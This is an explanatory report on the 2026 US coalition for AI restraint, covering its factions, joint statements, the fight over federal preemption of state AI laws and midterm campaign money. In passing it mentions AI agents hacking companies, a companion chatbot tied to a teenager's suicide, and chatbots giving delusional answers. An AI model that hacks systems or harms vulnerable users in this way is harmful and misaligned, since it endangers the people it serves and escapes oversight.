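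Creative workers object that companies trained models on their work and can now sell imitations of it. SAG-AFTRA wants performers to have the right to refuse digital copies of their faces and voices, or to be paid for them. The Human Artistry Campaign, an alliance of artists' groups, unions and record companies, wants AI developers to get permission to train on copyrighted works and to pay for them. A licensing deal could satisfy much of this demand without slowing frontier development, so some of these groups might leave the coalition once companies agreed to pay.

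Child-safety groups want rules on products that children already use. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with a companion chatbot, now runs the Blessed Mother Family Foundation. She and other bereaved parents support testing chatbots for suicide risk before release and banning designs that exploit a child's emotional attachment. They can describe harm that has already happened to their own families, which is harder for people worried about a future loss of control.

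State officials may join because they want to keep their power to legislate, whatever they think of AI. U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, defends that power. She wants any federal standard to be a floor that states can exceed, and told Semafor that Congress should respect laws such as Tennessee's protection of singers' voices. Some state politicians also have strong views on the dangers of AI. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), legislators behind three state laws called that summer's reports of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot". Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has proposed requiring a parent's permission before a child opens a companion-chatbot account.

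AI safety organizations worry most about systems that people can't control, but they disagree about how much to ask for. ControlAI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute want to halt the development of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every mental task. Others, such as Encode, concentrate on transparency and testing. The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that before the Hugging Face hack, he thought it was too early to force every company to slow down. But he already wanted any company that failed safety requirements to stop training frontier models until it could pass.

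Employees of AI companies join because their employers are racing one another. A company that slowed down alone could lose ground to less cautious rivals, so employees want government-backed checks that bind every company at once (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Some executives now share the concern. After the Hugging Face hack, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Earlier in the year, employees at Google and OpenAI had organized over the military use of AI, accusing officials in an open letter of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

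### A map of six factions

Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, sorts AI politics into six groups:

- The Tech Right thinks AI will bring abundance and wants one federal law to replace state rules. Its funders include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
- AI Safety thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules on frontier developers.
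- AI Populists object mainly to who controls AI.
- MAGA Populists share much of that distrust but are on the right.
- AI Ethics has influence on policy but doesn't spend on elections.
- Pragmatists work on the text of bills.

The map helps explain why AI Safety and AI Populists disagree about strategy. AI Safety wants both parties to champion AI restraint, while AI Populists want to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. A widely used campaign-finance tracker counts both groups as "pro-safety", but if the AI Populists succeed, restraint will become associated with one party, which AI Safety is trying to prevent.

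Several people and organizations fit more than one faction. The American Federation of Teachers helps fund an AI Populist group, but its president, Randi Weingarten, also helped draft a declaration with the Future of Life Institute that Steve Bannon endorsed. Humans First has its origins in AI Safety but is now a MAGA Populist organization. OpenAI is even harder to place because its president funds the Tech Right, while its chief scientist has asked in a signed letter for ways to slow AI down.

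Others don't clearly fit any of these categories. Garcia's concern comes from her son's death, and Lummis's from her view of the states. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, hopes to work with libertarian Republicans against AI-powered surveillance, according to Axios. Libertarians who fear government surveillance don't belong with either set of populists.

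Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) uses a simpler division, between populists and defenders of established institutions. This division explains why Bannon agrees with Sanders, but not why Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, is on their side. Gage's categories fit organizations with money and a program better than they fit individuals. A supporter of AI restraint who used them to choose allies would miss some of the most persuasive ones.

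### What a signature commits people to

Joint statements are the coalition's most visible achievement. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

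The best-known signatories have very different backgrounds. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Bannon, Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* also lists former members of Congress from both parties. Like Bannon, Rice and Mullen, these former members have left government and can't vote on a bill.

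Signatories gave different reasons, as Sunstein's account would suggest. The actor Stephen Fry doubted that anyone could understand or control superintelligence, while Moore called it immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous. They also seem to disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement doesn't specify who would judge the scientific consensus, how anyone would measure public support, or which kinds of training would be illegal in the meantime.

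Its organizers also overstated the public's support. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, claimed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The institute's poll found that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, so he apparently counted everyone else as opposing the race. In response to a more direct question in the poll, 64% opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

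*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which Bannon and Weingarten endorsed in March, is far more detailed. Its 33 principles include the superintelligence prohibition, off-switches, labels on AI-generated content, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. About 90 people met in New Orleans in January to work on it, and the organizers deliberately invited nobody from the industry. According to Nguyen, at least 94% of those present approved each position.

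That figure is weak evidence of how many conservatives or union members would agree, because the organizers chose the guests. An endorsement also does not always commit the organization it seems to. The Future of Life Institute at first listed the AFL-CIO as a signatory, then corrected this to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration but noted that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work.

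The 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" was signed by people who work at the companies they want restrained, but it asks for much less. It calls on the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they want the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

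akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. A count relayed by thezvi put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, using LinkedIn for staff numbers. Most employees therefore didn't sign, though Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta did. The list crosses company lines more clearly than party lines, but it does include Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, and Ben Buchanan, who did so in Biden's.

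People with very different views could sign because the request was modest. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while a colleague who signed was "not in favor of stopping". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who considers extinction a serious possibility, complained that the wording was "softpedaling" the danger. Thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and correct, since a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signatures.

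Signing these statements doesn't oblige anyone to support a particular bill, spend money or oppose a friendly politician. A joint statement is therefore good evidence that its signatories will appear together in public, but much weaker evidence that they would accept the same law. OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" while its president was funding the Tech Right's campaigns against state rules. Some statements don't call for restraint at all. In "We Must Act Now", published on 13 July, more than 200 economists, researchers and executives urged governments to prepare for AI's economic effects, according to CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026).

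### Where the demands meet and where they part

The table compares the groups' demands. "Main" marks a central demand, "backs" means that at least some leading members support it, and "split" means that members disagree about it. A dash means the demand isn't prominent among the group's demands. The entries are rough judgments, since every group contains dissenters.

| Group | Pause on superintelligence | Developer audits or reviews | Child protections | Copyright payment | Job protections | Data-center limits | State authority |
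|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populist conservatives | Backs | Main | Main | Backs | Backs | Split | Backs |
| Family and faith groups | Backs | Backs | Main | – | – | – | Backs |
| Unions | Backs | Backs | Backs | Backs | Main | Split | Backs |
| Creative workers | Backs | Backs | Backs | Main | Main | – | Backs |
| Child-safety groups | Backs | Backs | Main | – | – | – | Backs |
| State officials | – | Backs | Main | – | Backs | Split | Main |
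| AI safety organizations | Split | Main | Backs | – | – | – | Backs |
| AI company staff | Split | Backs | – | – | – | – | – |

Child protections, outside checks on developers, and the states' right to legislate have the widest support. Much of the apparently broad support for a pause comes from endorsements of the declaration. A parents' group that cares mainly about chatbots may have accepted the clause on superintelligence to get the rest of the declaration, and might not fight for that clause in Congress.

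The declaration leaves out copyright payment, data centers, preemption and open models. Data centers would have been hard to include because construction unions want the work of building them. Leaving such subjects out made the declaration easier to sign, but a bill's drafters can't always avoid them.

Disputes over speech and privacy could divide the coalition even on child safety, its most popular cause. A law that keeps minors off companion chatbots may require every user to prove their age, perhaps with a government ID. At the Humans First town hall in Manhattan, nearly everyone raised a hand when asked if they worried about mass surveillance, yet the group was supporting DeSantis's bill, which could lead to such age checks. Progressives also fear that conservative officials would use child-safety laws to restrict material about gay and transgender people. Conservatives suspect technology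 companies and liberals of censorship. David Sacks, then a leading architect of White House AI policy, called Humans First "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

Liability could divide bereaved parents from AI safety organizations. The parents want to sue companies, and Hawley's product-liability bill would help them. Republicans who dislike lawsuits might prefer audits, and a company might accept an audit rule if passing the audit protected it from lawsuits. AI safety organizations could see that as a good bargain because it would give them outside checks on frontier models, but the parents would lose their main way of holding a company responsible.

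Debates over job protections quickly turn to labor law. Unions want the power to bargain over the introduction of AI, but most Republicans have long opposed giving unions more power. Hawley and Toscano are exceptions. Immigration is even harder to avoid. Bannon wants to end the visas that technology companies use to hire foreign engineers, and many conservatives would apply the same logic to jobs that AI threatens. Many progressives want to stop immigration officers from using AI surveillance tools such as Palantir's, which supporters of mass deportation would want to keep.

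Two of the declaration's principles conflict over open models, which anyone can download and modify. One opposes AI monopolies, and open models let small companies and researchers work without depending on a few large developers. Another requires an off-switch that lets human operators shut down a powerful system quickly, but once a developer releases an open model, nobody can recall or shut down every copy. The companies are divided as well. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign a July letter defending open models. Amodei instead warned that they could be misused in cyberattacks and biological attacks, though Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban. A safety law that required approval before release could lose the support of people who joined the coalition to weaken the largest AI companies, because those companies would find it easiest to comply.

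## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Groups that want AI restraint for different reasons have cooperated most successfully in defending state laws. Since May 2025, technology companies, the White House and Republican leaders in Congress have tried several times to override those laws. After the first attempt met resistance, most new proposals included a concession to part of the coalition that opposed it. The table lists the attempts up to 4 December 2026.

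| Date | Attempt | Concession to opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | Few | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| 29 June 2025 | Blackburn–Cruz compromise | Five years, with exemptions for some laws on child safety and on names, images and voices | Collapsed in about a day |
| November–December 2025 | Defense bill | No public text | Republican leaders gave up |
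| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Asked Congress to spare state laws on child safety, data centers and state procurement | In force |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework, and a plan to attach preemption to children's bills | Federal protections for children | No statute |
| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Audits of developers, and states keep their rules on use | A narrower bill followed |
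| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Narrower override | Trahan is rewriting it |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan's federal floor | Stricter state laws survive | Full text not yet public |

### The case for one national standard

A developer usually releases one model to the whole country. If two states require different tests, the developer has to satisfy both, build two versions or leave one of the markets. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Sam Altman telling senators that it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 sets of rules.

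*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, objects to state rules that are hard to comply with. His example is online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect or keep to do it. States could also define AI products differently, so a company might not know which of its services a law covers. Schruers thinks small businesses would suffer most, and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

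Preemption can also be defended on democratic grounds. If a developer can't make a separate model for each state, the strictest state in effect sets the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. The gravest dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, also cross state borders. Even Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which criticized the 2025 moratorium, called the federal interest in such risks "important and legitimate", according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard*.

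CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects because companies would adopt AI faster. So about 94% of the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws hardly affect how fast companies adopt AI, about $39 billion is left. The estimate measures gains to the federal budget, not what companies spend on complying with state laws.

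The size of the "patchwork" is uncertain too. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, or fewer than one in eight. The Markup (2025) cites Stanford researchers who also counted 131 laws, but for all the years since 2016. The two counts must rest on very different definitions of an AI law. Many of these laws ban particular uses, such as sexual deepfakes, and add little to a developer's compliance costs.

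Alan Butler, executive director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), accepts the need for consistency but wants Congress to achieve it by copying the strongest state protections. He argues that a strong enough federal law would set a common standard, and courts could resolve direct contradictions through ordinary conflict preemption. Because conflict preemption applies only to conflicts between state and federal law, it wouldn't help a company caught between two states' laws, as in Schruers's age-verification example, unless the federal law covered the same subject.

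Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, argues that the states have acted because Congress hasn't. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and online child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. But his own bill, which he withdrew earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce, would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. A federal law on catastrophic risks would probably cover such rules on developers.

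Schruers, Butler and Fiefia all see a role for a federal law, so they disagree mainly about what it should require and whether states could go further. The 2025 moratorium included no federal standard. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, told Roll Call that the most common objection to it was that "you can't preempt something with nothing".

### The ten-year moratorium

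In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate planned to pass the bill through budget reconciliation, which requires each provision to affect the budget directly. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban to meet that requirement (Texas Tribune, 2025). His version let a state share in a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if it gave up regulating AI for ten years.

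The rewrite gave opponents a new argument. The $500 million was part of a federal broadband program, and Cantwell and outside groups warned that states that kept their AI laws could lose their share of the program's full $42 billion. This gave rural-state senators with no interest in AI a reason to oppose the moratorium. Axios (2025) reports that tying the moratorium to broadband "backfired".

Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium a top priority, and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill*, 2025). Opposition was much broader. In May, 40 state attorneys general asked Congress to reject the measure as "irresponsible" (StateScoop's *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject 'irresponsible' state AI law moratorium*). On 27 June, 17 Republican governors (2025), led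 by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium from the tax bill.

The governors praised the rest of the bill and endorsed Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. They objected to losing laws they already had, such as Arkansas's ban on using people's likenesses without consent and Utah's requirement that businesses tell customers when they are dealing with AI. They also complained that Congress was "burying" such a large change without public debate. A Republican could accept these arguments without taking a position on how dangerous AI is.

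The International Longshore and Warehouse Union told senators that the moratorium would stop states from protecting workers against automation. Parents whose children had died after online harm wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia, called the moratorium a license to sell dangerous products "with impunity". The Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, planned ads reminding Fox News and Newsmax viewers that conservative politicians, including Cruz, had warned about AI "going rogue".

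Cruz's most prominent Republican opponent was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Her state's ELVIS Act, which the Nashville music industry had championed, restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on a person's name, image and likeness. Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn said she was "pleased" that it would protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". If child-safety groups and artists had agreed with her, the coalition would have lost two of its most sympathetic members.

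The exemptions covered only laws that dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", according to the text quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. More than 130 organizations pointed out that a law written to restrict chatbots or voice cloning burdens AI by design, in a statement reproduced in the committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued that even the ELVIS Act could fall under the moratorium. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, opposed the new language, and the Writers Guild of America East told its members to call their senators.

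Blackburn abandoned the compromise less than 24 hours after agreeing to it (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). She said in a statement that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). That night she and Cantwell offered an amendment to remove the whole provision.

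### What the 99–1 vote measured

The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 after 4 a.m. on 1 July. The outcome had been in doubt two days earlier, though people often read the vote as near-unanimous support for state AI laws.

On 27 June The Texas Tribune reported that most of the 47 Democrats seemed ready to remove the moratorium, and named four Republicans among the moratorium's strongest opponents: Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. If every Democrat had joined these four, there would have been 51 votes to remove it. Without Blackburn there would have been 50, and an amendment fails on a tie.

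This is an estimate, because nobody published a formal count. Opponents may have had a few more Republicans, since John Cornyn of Texas was "concerned" about the provision and Susan Collins of Maine eventually cosponsored the amendment, according to Inside Privacy. The compromise might also have won over some of the others. Cruz said it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, whose account is stronger evidence because he was on the winning side, said that hours before the vote "it looked like the moratorium might have survived".

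When the compromise collapsed, Cruz withdrew it and urged the Senate to accept Blackburn's amendment. He suggested a voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, according to Axios (2025). By then, senators who favored preemption had nothing to gain by voting to keep a provision that its own sponsor had given up, and Cruz voted to remove it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator who voted to keep it, opposed the whole budget bill.

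Probably a little over 50 senators were therefore firmly opposed, most of them Democrats. The Republicans in the coalition mattered because they supplied the last few votes. Those votes would not have been enough if Democrats had split or Republicans had held a larger majority.

### The defense bill

In November 2025 Trump called for "one Federal Standard" and told Congress to put it in the annual defense bill or pass it separately. Sacks led a late push to add it to the defense bill, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. That bill has to pass every year, but unlike a reconciliation bill, it can be filibustered. With 53 Republican senators, preemption would have needed at least seven Democratic votes.

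The administration's allies never published a text, so opponents had no exemptions to examine and returned to their arguments from the summer. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties cited scams, deepfakes and harmful interactions with children and older people, according to their national association (NAAG, 2025). They also warned about chatbots whose "delusional" answers endanger users' mental health (JURIST, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025). More than 200 state legislators also wrote to Congress, according to The Washington Stand.

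Sanders opposed the plan again, joined by DeSantis and Spencer Cox of Utah, who had also signed the governors' letter in June. Hawley called it "a terrible provision". In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* (MacKenzie), Americans for Responsible Innovation listed parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers among the people who had mobilized, so the coalition had lasted five months without a permanent organization.

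Democratic leaders were less visible. On 1 December Jeffries declined to take a position, saying the issue hadn't reached the leadership, according to Common Dreams. The next day Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. He told reporters that preemption was something "you have to build a separate coalition on" (PYMNTS). The bill's final text, released that Sunday, left it out, according to MeriTalk.

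Scalise's comment describes the weakness of attaching preemption to must-pass bills. A large bill can pass with an unpopular provision only if it can spare the votes the provision loses, and twice in 2025 preemption lost too many.

### What Executive Order 14365 achieved

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, nine days after Scalise gave up. It relies on lawsuits, money and federal agencies.

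The order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Farmer (2026), in *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State AI*, lists the main legal theories for these challenges. One is that existing federal regulations already preempt some state laws. Another is the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from unduly burdening interstate trade even when Congress hasn't passed a law on the subject. The order also told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". A state can keep enforcing its law until a court blocks it.

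The order's funding threat uses the same broadband program as Cruz's moratorium. States expected to have about $21 billion left over after paying for their networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). Under the order, a state with "onerous" AI laws can't receive this leftover money. A fund of $500 million had been enough to start a revolt in the Senate, but the order gave senators no provision to vote on.

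The order also called for the White House to draft a national law that would leave in place state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure, and government purchase and use of AI. Those exemptions would satisfy many parents and some state officials, but they offered nothing to artists, unions or AI safety organizations.

The exemptions did not win over DeSantis, who said that an executive order "can't block states", or Bannon, who criticized the administration in a post he later deleted (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But some Republican officials may have been less willing to fight the President's agencies than to lobby Congress. When the Federal Communications Commission took up the preemption of state AI laws, attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, but only two of them were Republicans, according to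 Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Differences between the proposals might explain some of the drop from 36, but the change suggests that the Republican side of the coalition is weaker when its opponent is Trump.

Colorado is the clearest example of a state AI law that the administration may have weakened without a federal statute. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a milder law based on notices to consumers, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused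 the change, but if they did, the task force can weaken a state law without winning a case.

Connecticut enacted a broad AI law despite the threat. In May 2026, CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, to veto the bill, but he signed it.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's original act as invalid wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. A policy statement gives an agency's reading of the law, which a court can reject. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. In late November it was still unclear whether the FTC's theory or the task force's lawsuits would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

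### An offer to child-safety groups

On 20 March 2026, the White House published its legislative framework, which proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". Schruers welcomed its emphasis on American leadership in AI. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

The framework still needed a bill that could pass. After the two failures of 2025, the administration and House Republican leaders planned to add preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS, citing a Washington Post newsletter. The package was attractive because Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to design their products to avoid certain harms to children, had 75 cosponsors from both parties, more than enough to end a filibuster.

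The plan also addressed Blackburn's July 2025 objection that Congress couldn't block state laws until it passed federal protections such as her own bill. Her objection suggested that she might accept preemption in exchange for those protections. Child-safety groups would have had to choose between a federal law they had wanted for years and their allies' state laws on other subjects.

In December 2025 a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen children's bills. The narrower ones often had bipartisan support, but the parties disagreed about whether broader bills, including the Kids Online Safety Act, should override state rules. By late November 2026 neither the framework nor the package had led to a law.

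### A bargain over frontier developers

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Earlier proposals had mostly tried to satisfy parents and artists with exemptions. The draft would let states keep their rules on how people use AI, which cover most of what parents, artists and unions want from state law. It would freeze only state rules on how companies build AI and offer a federal replacement for them.

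The draft applied to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained the most powerful models. They would have to:

- publish a plan for managing the most severe risks from their models
- hire licensed independent auditors every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems
- disclose before each new release which risks they had assessed, what they found and what they did about it.

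A company could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, which might ruin a company near the revenue threshold but not the largest developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would handle oversight and receive $300 million over three years.

The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to do so by helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack, or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight. This definition covers the main fears of AI safety organizations, but not a chatbot that encourages one teenager to kill himself or a company that replaces its staff with software.

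Both the freeze on state laws and the new duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The bargain was therefore less one-sided than the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal rules in return. But a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Democratic leaders were preparing their own AI agenda for the midterms, which a deal with Obernolte would complicate.

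Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with a narrower override. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Section 9(b) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on these developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Savings clauses exempt laws that apply to everyone, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and state procurement.

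By then the only state AI laws clearly at risk were those on frontier developers. AI safety organizations care most about these laws, and the governors who led the Republican revolt in 2025 care least about them. On 22 November 2026 the National Governors Association took a bipartisan position that fits this division fairly well. The association wants the federal government to oversee national and international risks and the states to govern the use of AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. If that satisfies Republican governors, AI safety organizations could lose their most influential conservative allies in any fight over developer rules.

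Some Republicans in the states would be dissatisfied with the bill. Keith reports that Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption provision in it because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Section 9(b) would probably also block the parts of his Utah bill on safety protocols and incident reports. How much authority the savings clauses preserve for states would depend on the courts. A company that adapts another firm's model for sale could count as a developer or a user, and a judge who read "developer" broadly would leave the states with less authority.

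### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November, about two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would let states keep stronger laws. This would meet the coalition's central demand.

The rewrite also removes most of what the industry wanted in return for accepting audits, since the patchwork of state laws that Schruers complained about would remain. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted as supporters, even for the July version. Obernolte's reluctance to sign on to the rewrite suggests that some Republicans saw preemption as a condition for supporting federal safety rules.

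A floor also raises the question of who decides which of two laws is stricter. Suppose a state requires yearly audits that cover more kinds of harm, and the federal act requires audits every six months that cover fewer. Each law is stricter in one respect. Unless the final text specifies how to compare them, courts will have to decide.

At the panel on 1 December, Butler did not expect the President to sign an AI bill within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law in that time. Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would be comprehensive.

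The defense bill that Congress is completing in December 2026 gives Republicans one more chance to preempt state AI laws before they lose their majorities. Lau and colleagues describe the chip-export proposals for the bill but report no new attempt at preemption. Negotiators could still add a preemption provision, but it would again need Democratic votes in the Senate.

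## Campaign money, data centers and the 2026 midterm elections

Less than two months after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI enforcement from the budget bill, technology investors announced Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million for the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future would support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding back the industry.

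Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes the method as building a very large reserve of money, using it to punish candidates who want regulation, and spreading some of it among allies in both parties. If the method works, other politicians drop the subject and the group never has to spend against them.

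### Committees and donors

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million each, according to Gage. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Andreessen and Horowitz are among the largest investors in AI companies, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). All four donors could profit from the single national standard that the group wants in place of state laws.

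Leading the Future has a separate arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and gave each arm $10 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)). According to figures Citation Needed compiled by July, the network had spent $7.2 million supporting Democrats and $9.3 million supporting Republicans, but it had also spent $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans. The White House nonetheless objected to any help for Democrats. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* relays an NBC News report in which a person familiar with Trump's thinking called it "a slap in the face".

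Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI. It has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, $40 million of the $80 million it raised. Anthropic would have to obey any rules on frontier developers, but it competes with OpenAI, and rules that require what Anthropic already does would cost its rivals more.

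Public First Action doesn't name most of its other donors, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes it for this. Leading the Future's main committee does disclose its donors, but the network also includes a nonprofit that doesn't have to.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, the groups Gage classes as AI Populists, want to make the industry's money a liability for anyone who accepts it. Guardrails Alliance draws on employees of AI companies and on two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. The unions have members whose work AI could replace, while the employees may lose money if restraint lowers the value of their shares. Tomorrow Together is a Democratic group mainly interested in winning elections. Its leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024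 campaign.

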